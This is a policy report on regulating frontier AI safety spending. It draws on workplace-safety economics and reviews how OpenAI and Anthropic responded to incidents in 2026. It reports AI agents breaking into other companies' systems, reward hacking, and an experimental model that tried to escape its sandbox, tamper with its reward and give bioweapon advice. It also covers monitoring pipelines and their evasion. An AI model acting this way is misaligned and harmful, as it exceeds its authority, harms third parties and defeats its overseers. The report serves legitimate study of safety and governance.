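Gan and the AI Futures Project disagree about when to slow capability research. The AI Futures Project wants most of the slowdown late, when the danger is greatest and stronger AI systems can help with safety research. It criticises fixed compute shares because most of the time they gain comes early. In Gan's calculations, the best rules cut capability research mostly at the start, because knowledge gained early protects everything that follows.

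Much of the disagreement is about whether safety research becomes more productive as AI improves. Gan's baseline assumes that it doesn't. The best ratio of safety compute to customer compute would rise over the period only if safety research became more than three times as productive. That is quite possible if AI agents become as useful for alignment as the AI Futures Project expects.

The model also assumes that the danger ends with the 18-month period. In one variant where the danger continues, a constant version of the rule leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. The company in Gan's model has no aims of its own and obeys the regulator perfectly, so the model can't show how a real developer would try to get around a spending floor.

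### Telling safety research from capability research

A developer's easiest way around a spending floor is to label other work as safety research. Gan notes that a cloud company can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that telling whether an experiment serves safety or capabilities is much harder. Some work also serves both purposes.

Anthropic's current figure leaves out compute that advances safety and capabilities equally. A legal minimum of 5 percent would give the company a reason to count some of it. It could comply by relabelling 0.6 percent of its total compute, without doing any new research. Auditors might not notice, given the margin of error that Dean and Larsen expect.

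The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the research they do with their safety allocation, so that auditors don't have to classify it as safety or capability research. A company that used the allocation for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the results with its rivals. Companies would have to publish all results and most code, except code that would reveal a model's design. Researchers could ask auditors to keep more of the work secret, but the auditors would make sure that any capability advance was published.

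Publication discourages this kind of cheating but makes some safety work less useful. A company may keep its newest model and best training methods out of experiments it has to publish, although those are what most need testing. Attackers could also use published descriptions of monitoring to learn how to avoid it. Published capability advances help every developer move faster, which the rule was meant to prevent.

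The AI Futures Project suggests that auditors could instead check privately that the compute goes to safety and estimate how much the results would help the company's own models. The regulator would then adjust the floor to allow for those benefits. This would protect secrets but require the difficult judgements that publication was supposed to avoid.

Those judgements matter more than they may seem to. Gan compared rules that a regulator must choose before knowing how safety research works. It made little difference whether the regulator knew how productive the research was. But when customers could use all the freed compute, a regulator who didn't know whether the research also advanced capabilities could choose a rule that left the chance of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than a well-informed choice would.

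Governments could limit risk directly, which would avoid the need to count compute. The AI Futures Project considers this the best system if governments can run it well. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk, and a company might have to stay below, for example, a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. Developers would then benefit from any measure that lowered the estimate, including an expensive monitor or a delay. But companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use the system to punish a company it disliked. Rules based on compute shares are cruder but leave less room for such pressure and abuse.

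### Do such rules protect the largest companies?

Critics of AI regulation often object that it protects incumbents, because a large company can afford compliance costs that would put a small one out of business. If audits and reports cost $5 million a year, that would equal about 0.03 percent of what Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026, but a quarter of the revenue of a startup with $20 million in annual sales.

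The usual reply is to exempt small companies. Most of California's duties begin at $500 million in revenue, and the same $5 million would be 1 percent of that. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests rules that apply once a company's yearly spending on AI research or compute passes a certain level. Such rules could also cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as an insider sabotaging the company's safety systems.

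Exempting small companies leaves a gap, because one could build a dangerous model, perhaps by learning from a larger company's published work. The EU avoids this gap by applying its rules according to the compute used to train a model, but they can then apply to a developer with little revenue.

The objection applies more strongly to spending floors. A startup training its first frontier model may have no customers, so it couldn't use 70 percent of its compute to serve them. Even a well-funded challenger would struggle to overtake the leaders if it could use only 5 percent of its compute for capability research. The AI Futures Project intends to slow only AI above a specified capability level, so a newcomer could catch up to that level but would find it difficult to go further.

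Keeping newcomers out also has a benefit in Jensen and colleagues' main model, where fewer developers mean fewer chances of disaster. But the few companies left may do a poor job of overseeing the rules. Under the accord, the six signatories will meet to establish safety standards, and the Institute for Security and Technology raises the same concern about tests that CAISI would develop with the firms it measures. Leading companies that help write the tests can favour methods that suit their own systems. Publishing the tests and giving independent researchers and smaller developers a say in them would help more than exempting small companies from the paperwork, which doesn't solve that problem.

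## What other industries show about money, demand and enforcement

Researchers can't test most of these policies on frontier developers, because there are only a handful of developers and governments rarely treat similar ones differently. Other industries offer better tests. There are thousands of mines and factories, a tax or price change often affects only some of them, and many must report injuries to a regulator.

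### Airlines and factories short of money

Less profitable airlines have more accidents. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after running costs) in the previous year. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42.

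The link between higher earnings and fewer accidents became stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because good managers both earn more and have fewer accidents. The effect seemed largest for small airlines, and there was no clear effect for the largest ones. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the aviation regulator may watch them more closely.

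Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from 25,380 American workplaces between 2002 and 2009 to the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. Companies with more debt had more injuries the following year. That alone doesn't show that debt was the cause, because a badly run company may both borrow heavily and neglect safety. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore studied three events that changed some companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

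- In 2004, Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. They brought back $312 billion.
- Credit markets froze in late 2007, so companies with a lot of debt due in 2008 struggled to replace it.
- Oil prices rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to more than $130 in 2008 and then fell sharply. This changed how much cash oil companies had for the workplaces they owned in other industries.

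Injuries fell at companies that gained cash and rose at those that lost it. Cohn and Wardlaw calculate that injuries fall by 8 to 12 percent when a company's annual cash flow rises by 14.6 percent of its assets, which is one standard deviation in their sample. Few policies would change a company's cash by that much. The 2004 tax holiday gave companies with foreign profits access to cash worth about 4 percent of their assets, and their injuries fell by about 2.4 percent relative to similar companies.

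The tax holiday is the best of the three tests. The oil test included only 19 companies, and in the debt test, the companies with debt due in 2008 already differed from the others before the crisis.

More money doesn't always mean fewer accidents. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, the researcher Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Airlines close to their profit goal had more accidents, perhaps because a small saving on safety could be enough to reach it. A publicly traded AI developer will face similar pressure whenever its profits are close to what investors expect.

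### Tax changes and injuries

State taxes provide a more direct test of tax policy. *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* (2018), a draft paper, covers 13 increases and 20 cuts in American states' corporate tax rates. The increases averaged 0.8 percentage points. In the year after an increase, injury rates at workplaces in the affected states rose by 6 percent relative to workplaces in states that hadn't changed their taxes. The rise was 9.4 percent relative to workplaces in counties just across the state border, where economic conditions were similar. Tax cuts had no comparable effect.

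Lost cash can't explain an effect that large. If a workplace earns a profit equal to 10 percent of its assets, a 0.8-percentage-point increase in its tax rate costs it 0.08 percent of its assets. At the rate implied by the 2004 tax holiday, losing that much cash would raise injuries by about 0.05 percent, less than a hundredth of the reported increase.

Pressure on managers may explain part of the gap. The effect was strongest at companies that met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts, and in industries where unions had little bargaining power. Managers at such companies may cut safety because investors are unlikely to notice. But 13 tax increases are a small sample, and the estimate may also reflect other changes in those states.

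The result also conflicts with the earlier extension of Jensen and colleagues' model, in which a profit tax made developers slightly safer. That calculation assumed developers could always pay for the safety work they wanted and had no profit forecast to meet.

### Why a boom can make mines more dangerous

High demand brings a company more money, but it also means that each hour spent on safety loses more sales. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates these two effects using data on American metal mines between 1983 and 2015. World markets set metal prices, which no single American mine can move, so a price change works much like an experiment on the mine.

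In their model, a mine chooses its output, q, and its safety equipment, E, to maximise:

profit = pq − κA − RE

Here p is the price of the metal, A is the number of accidents, κ (kappa) is what each accident costs the mine, and R is the cost of a unit of safety equipment. More output causes more accidents, partly because the mine has to dig in riskier places and partly because workers can't train while they dig. A higher metal price encourages the mine to dig more and train less. It also makes the mine more creditworthy, which lowers R and helps it buy equipment. The model doesn't predict which effect is larger.

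In the data, the first effect was larger. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 10 percent, injuries per full-time worker rose by about 1.5 percent the next quarter. Routine inspections found about 1.3 percent more violations of safety rules, so the mines were taking less care as well as producing more. Injuries also rose among workers who had been at the mine for more than six months, so the increase didn't come only from mines hiring new workers, who are injured more often, during a boom.

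Charles and colleagues then looked at mines whose owner also had a mine producing a different metal. If the price of silver rises, the owner of a silver mine and a gold mine has more cash to spend on both, but digging for gold is no more profitable than before. A 10 percent rise in the price of the other mine's metal reduced injuries by about 0.2 percent. The extra cash improved safety slightly, but the effect was much smaller than that of a price rise at the mine itself. The two effects aren't strictly comparable, because the owner may pass on only part of the extra cash.

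Injuries also seemed to rise more with prices at mines with better access to cash. After a 10 percent rise in the price of a mine's own metal, injuries rose by about 0.7 percent if the mine's owner had no other mines and 1.6 percent if the owner had several. A likely reason is that owners short of cash use some of the extra money to fix safety problems they couldn't afford to fix before, while owners with plenty of cash have already bought the equipment they want. The difference between the two groups falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

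Frontier developers are more like the second group. When customers want more compute than a developer has, every chip running a safety test could be earning money instead. A developer can also switch chips from safety tests to serving customers far faster than a mine can dig a new tunnel.

Evidence from exports is less consistent. Li and Liang (2022), in *Can Exports Be Pain Relievers?*, found that an extra $1,000 of exports per worker reduced injury rates in American manufacturing by 0.7 percent. Charles and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hummels and co-authors that found more injuries and sickness when exports grew. One possible reason mines and exporters differ is that Li and Liang studied demand that rose because other countries opened their markets. Such a change can last for years, long enough for a factory to buy safer machines and train its staff, while a metal price may fall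 again within months.

### Higher wages

*Minimum Wages and Workplace Injuries* (Davies, Park and Stansbury, 2024) used all of California's claims from 2000 to 2019 for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injuries at work. In jobs where the minimum wage determined everyone's pay, raising it by 10 percent increased the injury rate by 11 percent. Employers may have made up for the higher wages by demanding faster work or spending less on safety.

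The opposite happened in construction. Some states have prevailing wage laws, which set minimum pay on public building projects. *The Effect of Prevailing Wage Law Repeals and Enactments on Injuries* (Li, Zorigtbaatar and colleagues, 2019) found that repealing these laws raised construction injury rates by 11.6 to 13.1 percent, with the largest increase for the most serious injuries. The laws had supported benefits that paid for safety training and encouraged experienced workers to stay. So a wage policy may affect safety more through training and experience than through the employer's costs.

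Neither result transfers easily to safety researchers. They earn far more than the minimum wage, and most of the people a developer might harm are not its employees.

### Inspections and protection for whistleblowers

Studies of inspections can easily mislead because inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident or a complaint. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) explains that these workplaces may differ from the rest in ways that researchers can't see. A workplace also tends to improve after an unusually bad year, even if the inspection has no effect.

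California avoided this problem by choosing some workplaces to inspect at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the state hadn't inspected. Injuries fell by 9.5 percent after an inspection, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26 percent. The researchers found no effect on jobs, sales or the chance that a company would close.

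The U.S. Department of Labor rated this evidence moderate rather than strong in a review with the same title. Levine and his colleagues didn't know which other workplaces had been in the draw, so they had to choose the comparison group themselves.

The same researchers later studied inspections by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which used a lottery to choose among dangerous workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports the results for 13,251 workplaces. Those chosen for inspection had 3 percent fewer injuries that kept people off work over about four years than those not chosen. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

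The true effect may be larger than 3 percent. Inspectors never reached about a fifth of the chosen workplaces, and they visited about a quarter of the comparison group within three years. Both shrink the measured difference between the two groups. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each random inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 percent. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many by inspecting the workplaces where a visit was likely to help most.

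Inspections seem to be good value even by the smaller estimate. Each cost OSHA about $3,400 and, according to Arnold Ventures, prevented 0.8 injuries, which works out to $4,250 per injury prevented. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate, very roughly, that an injury costs the employer $99,000. Levine (2012) told Congress that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. If so, employers were neglecting safety measures that would have paid for themselves, perhaps because the savings arrive slowly and are hard to measure. An AI developer might neglect cheap safety work for the same reason, in which case an outside check could help at little cost to the developer.

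Employees can also report dangers that inspectors miss, if they don't fear losing their jobs. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) studied American states whose courts stopped employers from firing workers for blowing the whistle or claiming compensation for an injury. They attribute 14 percent of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994 to this change. Laws passed by state legislatures to protect such workers also improved safety, but only where the penalties for breaking them were strong enough. The effect of the whistleblower protections in California's AI law may therefore depend on the penalties developers face for ignoring them.

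### Why a fuel tax works differently from a compute tax

Supporters of a compute tax might point to fuel taxes, which give carmakers a reason to develop cleaner cars. If a government adds 20 cents to the price of a litre of petrol, a car that burns 1,500 litres a year costs its owner an extra $300, while one that burns 750 litres costs an extra $150. Drivers will therefore pay more to buy the efficient car, which makes research into efficient engines more profitable. Each litre of petrol releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide whoever burns it, so the tax rises in proportion to the harm.

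The harm from an hour of compute depends on how it is used. A developer would pay the same tax whether it used the hour to train a dangerous model or to find out that the model is dangerous. Unlike a fuel tax, which favours efficient engines, a compute tax doesn't make safe research more profitable than dangerous research, though it may still reduce risk by slowing everyone down.

A compute tax would steer research towards using fewer chips. A developer that learned to build the same model with half the chips would halve its tax bill, but the model would be just as dangerous and the next one would be cheaper to build. A fuel tax also encourages efficiency, and drivers may travel further once they own an efficient car, but each litre they save still avoids some pollution.

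The closest equivalent of a fuel tax would be a charge on dangerous behaviour itself, such as AI agents diverting computing capacity from their owners' purposes, as they do in Pinter's model. Governments can measure how much fuel is sold, but nobody can reliably measure diverted capacity, especially if the agents are hiding it.

### Comparing the results

Most of these studies measured harm but not the effort to prevent it. Cohn and Wardlaw note that companies don't generally track their safety spending.

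| Lever | Effect on safety effort | Effect on harm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline's profit margin 7.6 points higher | Not measured | 7.4% fewer accidents the next year | Rose |
| Cash worth about 4% of assets, from a tax holiday | Not measured | About 2.4% fewer injuries | Cohn and Wardlaw |
| State profit tax 0.8 points higher on average | Not measured | 6% higher injury rate; no similar effect from tax cuts | *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* |
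| Price of a mine's own metal up 10% | 1.3% more safety violations | 1.5% more injuries per worker | Charles and colleagues |
| Price of sister mines' metals up 10% | Not measured | 0.2% fewer injuries per worker | Charles and colleagues |
| Exports up $1,000 per worker | Not measured | 0.7% lower injury rate | Li and Liang |
| Minimum wage up 10% | Not measured | 11% higher injury rate in fully affected jobs | Davies and colleagues |
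| Random inspection, California | Not measured | 9.5% fewer injuries | Levine and colleagues |
| Selection for random inspection, federal | Not measured | 3% fewer serious injuries, borderline evidence | Arnold Ventures |
| Fuel tax | Rewards research into efficient engines | Rises in proportion to the harm | Reasoning only |
| Compute tax | Makes safety and capability research both dearer | Depends on how hard capable systems are to keep safe | Reasoning only |

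Frontier AI has the opposite gap. Developers have published some figures on how much compute goes to safety, but nobody can count the disasters this work prevented. Neither spending data nor outcome data alone shows how much safety an extra dollar buys.

### How much of this applies to AI

Researchers could detect these effects because injuries are common. In Cohn and Wardlaw's sample, about 4 in 100 workers were injured each year. Fatal airline accidents were too rare for precise estimates, at about one per airline every six years, so Rose relied mainly on a count of all accidents. A global AI disaster has never happened. Suppose five developers each had a 1 percent chance per year of causing one, and a policy cut that to 0.8 percent. The policy would prevent one disaster a century on average, which no study could detect in time to be useful.

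Researchers could count smaller AI failures instead, such as an agent that breaks out of its test environment. Rose similarly studied airline incidents, which are dangerous events that cause no serious harm. Among small airlines, a profit margin one percentage point higher was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents, but among large airlines, higher profits were associated with more. Rose warns that careful airlines may report more of their incidents. A developer with good monitoring would likewise find more failures than one that doesn't look for them, so a regulator shouldn't treat a low count as proof of safety.

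Small failures may also have different causes from large ones. The most common workplace injuries come from falls, overexertion and contact with objects. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 killed 15 workers, and Cohn and Wardlaw report that investigators partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve, a problem that preventing falls wouldn't have fixed. In AI, small failures could be an even poorer guide to large ones, because a model that intended to cause serious harm would have a reason to behave well until it acted.

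An employer bears part of the cost when a worker is hurt. It loses working time, may have to offer higher wages for dangerous jobs, and can face higher insurance premiums because insurers consider its injury record. The employer may therefore find safety worth buying once it has the cash. An AI developer would bear only a small part of the harm from a global disaster, so it has less reason to spend extra cash on protection against one.

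The mining model shows how much this could matter. Suppose, to keep it simple, that equipment plays no role and that accidents rise with the square of output, so that A = aq²/2, where a is a constant. The most profitable output is then:

q = p/(κa)

If the mine bears half as much of the cost of each accident, κ halves, output doubles and accidents quadruple. Each increase in the metal price then adds four times as many accidents as before. Charles and colleagues didn't report this calculation, but it suggests a boom is more dangerous in an industry where most of the harm falls on outsiders.

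Insurance is unlikely to close that gap. An insurer can raise a factory's premium after a bad year because it has thousands of past claims to learn from. It has no past claims for AI catastrophes, and a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer as well. Premiums could still encourage developers to prevent smaller, more frequent failures, such as leaks of customers' data.

The evidence that more money improves safety is weakest for companies like the leading developers. Rose found no clear effect at the largest airlines, and in Cohn and Wardlaw's data the response to extra cash was stronger at companies with more debt. Anthropic, Google and Meta all have plenty of cash. The results may apply better to a smaller developer that has to choose between paying for a safety test and paying next month's compute bill. None of the industries studied was a race for a single prize, so developers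 are probably under more pressure to put speed before safety than the mines were.

Inspections should carry over best to things an inspector can see, such as whether monitors are running and whether the company has secured its model weights. An OSHA inspector can check for guard rails against a written standard, but an AI inspector has no such standard for loss of control.

Regulators could still choose inspections by lottery. There are too few frontier developers to compare inspected companies with uninspected ones, since even a comparison of 13,251 workplaces gave a borderline result. But each developer runs many separate projects, and auditors could choose some of them at random for close inspection. They could then compare how often agents broke the rules in those projects and in the rest, as long as they watched both groups equally closely afterwards.

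## What has moved AI developers' safety effort: incidents, laws, prices and taxes compared

OpenAI and Anthropic both increased their safety effort several times in 2026 by pausing training, moving staff and holding back models. The taxes they owed hardly changed during that time. There are too few cases for a statistical test, but the dates and the companies' explanations give some idea of what prompted each increase.

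### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that nobody noticed at first.

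OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. It then reviewed the affected projects and let each resume only when it was secure enough. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Secure computing environments were in short supply, so the company moved safety and alignment projects into them first, which helped safety research in a way that would not appear in a budget.

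The company also expanded its monitoring, which before the breach hadn't covered every run in which a model used tools. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If an alert suggests a serious security violation, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

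The breach was only one reason for these measures. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pause development at that level. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although it named both the breach and Astra in its post. The breach clearly explains the initial shutdown, and the finding about Astra explains the strictest rules, which apply to that model. Either could explain the two-week pause in reinforcement learning.

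On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU reports that the company wanted to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

### Anthropic before and after its own incidents

Anthropic had increased its safety effort months before it reported any break-ins by its models. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was reward hacking (finding ways to earn rewards without doing the task). In April it paused all changes for about a month to its reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn. Staff had been creating environments faster than the company could check them. It flagged more than 10 percent of those in use and reinstated them only after fixing them.

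That same month, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explained that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers and staff were using many more autonomous agents. The 150 engineers equalled about 3 percent of the 5,300 people Anthropic employed later in the year.

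The reassignment does not appear to have been a response to the summer's incidents, because by early summer most teams had already met the security targets that allowed them to return to their normal work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported it alongside the pauses that followed those incidents, which makes it look like a response to them.

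On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations' systems during tests in an outside company's environment. OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic to review 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic then paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement-learning environments.

On 19 August, Constantin reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause. Anthropic revealed its partial pauses twelve days later. Anthropic may have meant only that it didn't need a pause as broad as OpenAI's, but the two companies' actions differed less than their public statements did.

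On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. At Anthropic's average cost per employee, 100 people cost about $130 million a year, roughly a sixth of its estimated annual spending on safety compute. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

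Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed the delay of "more than a month", as Tech Trenches points out in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. Outsiders never saw the original schedule and can't check when training starts, but Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

### The changes side by side

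OpenAI also made two smaller changes. In December 2025 it advertised for a head of preparedness, a post that had no dedicated permanent holder for part of that year (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In May 2026 it published a document showing how its safety practices matched California's and the EU's rules (Rework, *OpenAI Just Published Its Frontier Governance Framework. Here's the CTO Decision*, 2026).

Throughout this period, US companies could immediately deduct the cost of domestic research and data-centre equipment. From January 2026 the chip tariff exempted most of what frontier developers buy, and demand for chips was high. The last column of the table lists other policies that were new or about to start.

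| Date | Change | Resources moved | Stated reason | Policy background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | OpenAI seeks a head of preparedness | $550,000 salary plus equity | To fill a demanding post that feeds into release decisions | California's AI law about to start |
| February 2026 | Anthropic discards part of a training run | Three days of training | Reward hacking | California's law and the chip tariff in force since January |
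| April 2026 | Anthropic strengthens security and freezes training environments | About 150 product engineers; a freeze of about a month | Growing exposure to attack; flawed environments | As in February |
| May 2026 | OpenAI publishes its governance framework | Not disclosed | To show how its practices fit California's and the EU's rules | EU power to impose fines due in August |
| July–August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training and widens monitoring | Two weeks of reinforcement learning; about 20% extra compute for monitored work | Hugging Face breach; Astra's hacking ability | EU fines possible from August |
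| August 2026 | Anthropic pauses hacking tests and some training | Several weeks of riskier training | Its models' break-ins | EU fines possible from August |
| September 2026 | OpenAI halts the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Lost or delayed revenue, amount unknown | Unauthorised behaviour | White House accord signed the next day |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays pre-training | At least six weeks; more than 100 additional staff | A higher standard of safety | Accord signed; new export rule on remote chip use |

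Five of the eight changes followed something a company had learned about its own models or defences. Only the governance framework's stated purpose was to comply with a law. In February and April, Anthropic acted on problems it had found internally, so a large change doesn't require public embarrassment.

The table probably exaggerates the role of incidents, because a pause after a break-in makes headlines, while companies are unlikely to announce that a safety team got fewer chips because prices rose. The stated reasons also come from companies that want to appear responsible.

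### Why shared costs don't explain the differences

Federal tax law didn't change between June and August 2026, so it can't explain why OpenAI paused training in August and not in June. It also can't easily explain why OpenAI stopped more of its work than Anthropic did that summer, since neither company owed tax on profits.

Meta and Google were subject to the same tax code and had similar incidents. According to KTVU, a break-in by Meta's Muse model at another company was disclosed on 5 August. Meta attributed it to a misconfiguration during tests by Irregular, a security startup. On 18 September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May.

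Meta's public explanation concerned a faulty test, while OpenAI and Anthropic described broad changes to training and security. But less is known about what Meta changed internally, and Anthropic's pauses weren't publicly known for weeks either. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it depends less on businesses trusting its models. Similar taxes and chip markets didn't produce the same public response, but this comparison doesn't show that Meta did less for safety or explain why the responses differed.

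If Anthropic can serve customers with the chips that pre-training would have used, the revenue partly offsets the cost of a six-week delay. A boom in demand could therefore make it cheaper to delay a training run, while also discouraging developers from running more safety checks.

Neither the two companies' accounts of their August measures nor the reports of Anthropic's November delay mention taxes, wages or the price of compute as a reason for doing more. This is only weak evidence that they had no effect, because a company can adjust its budget without explaining why. The tax law of July 2025 also provides little evidence about the effect of taxes. OpenAI was still looking for a head of preparedness that December, but because it made no profit, it had saved no tax under the law that year.

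### Where a law may have mattered

The best-documented effect of a law is on developers' paperwork. OpenAI's governance framework described existing practices in terms that regulators in California and the EU could use. Rework's account does not show that OpenAI spent more on safety as a result, but outsiders can compare the published framework with the company's conduct.

California's law could also have influenced the August pause. The law requires OpenAI to follow its own safety framework, so if that framework included the commitment to pause at the "Critical" level, carrying on could have broken the law. The fine would have been small, but a company preparing to sell shares might fear a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules.

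Anthropic's promises constrained it less. In February 2026 it had revised its safety policy and dropped what many had read as a commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. The revision also shows a weakness of laws that enforce companies' promises, since a company can change a promise before keeping it becomes expensive.

EU fines became possible in August, the same month both companies announced new measures. That timing alone is poor evidence that the fines prompted the measures, and neither company's post mentions the EU's rules. The White House accord can't have caused the summer's changes, because the companies signed it on 29 September.

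Developers might also act early because they expect stricter rules. On 30 November, Amodei called for laws that would block companies from training or deploying models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved too. Following such a rule voluntarily would reduce Anthropic's cost of complying with a later law and might help persuade legislators that the rule was workable. But if Anthropic expected strict rules, it was also trying to soften them. In October, according to Tech Trenches, it had been promoting a much narrower draft bill, under which the government could have asked a court to halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

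### Share sales, employees and competition

OpenAI and Anthropic both planned to sell shares to the public, which gave them reason to look responsible and to keep customers happy. In early September they seemed to choose differently. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic promised 85 percent fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and about 60 percent fewer on cybersecurity for some users. Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean weaker protection, because a better classifier makes fewer mistakes. But the planned share sales can't by themselves explain both choices.

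Anthropic's November delay followed its share sale, which raised $81 billion. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding it, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay.

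Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic's warnings about AI in 2026 repeatedly appeared close to product launches or financing events. But by its own account, the company had at least five such events between June and November, so a warning could easily fall near one by chance. The prospectus is better evidence about motive because it presented the delay as a business risk before investors bought any shares, which would be an odd way to advertise it. Anthropic may have delayed training for other reasons and publicised the decision later, when it suited the company.

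*Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests a commercial motive that doesn't depend on the share price. Racing to build the biggest models costs billions and may not be the best way to win customers. On this view, a developer could slow down partly because it expects to earn more from the models it already has. This motive fits a delay to pre-training better than it fits OpenAI's monitoring, which uses extra compute on every run it covers and brings in no obvious sales.

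Employees also pressed for caution. By the end of August, many Anthropic staff and some of its leaders had signed a letter calling for coordination on the pace of development. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over fears that self-improving AI could destroy humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. This pressure could have contributed to the November delay, but Coxon's resignation came too late to affect the August measures.

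Several safety leaders had recently left OpenAI when it announced its pause, including Joshua Achiam, Sandhini Agarwal and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). A company can therefore give safety more compute while losing some of the people who know best how to use it.

Competition works against safety effort. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), people in the industry say the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That makes it harder to dismiss the delay as publicity that required no sacrifice, although in the meantime Anthropic kept selling Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it had released three weeks before the announcement.

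The developers' own discoveries best explain most of the changes. The timing within each company fits, and both companies strengthened the kind of isolation and monitoring that had just failed. The November delay is harder to explain. It followed months of incidents, staff pressure and calls for regulation, and any of these could have contributed, even though Amodei said that no particular incident prompted it.

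### Activity and results

Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Amodei. This number measures work done, but doesn't show how serious the problems were, how many an attacker could have used or how many remain. A company that buys a better tool for finding flaws will report a higher number even if its systems are no safer than a rival's.

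An experiment at Anthropic comes closer to measuring results. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which earlier models had cheated or could have, then tested it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and attacked simulated systems belonging to other companies. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved much better.

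This comparison is good evidence that removing faulty environments can make a model safer, but weaker evidence of how much the April freeze achieved, because it sets a model trained on many bad environments against models from Anthropic's normal process. To measure the freeze's effect, researchers would have to compare a model trained on the environments as they were before the freeze with one trained on the repaired versions. Anthropic also ran the tests itself, and models can behave differently when they detect that a scenario may be simulated.

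The spring's work didn't prevent the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. The company acknowledged that its security effort hadn't covered evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. It suspects that its work on training environments prevented worse incidents, and that remaining flaws in those environments contributed to those that occurred. Both explanations may be true, but together they are consistent with almost any number of incidents.

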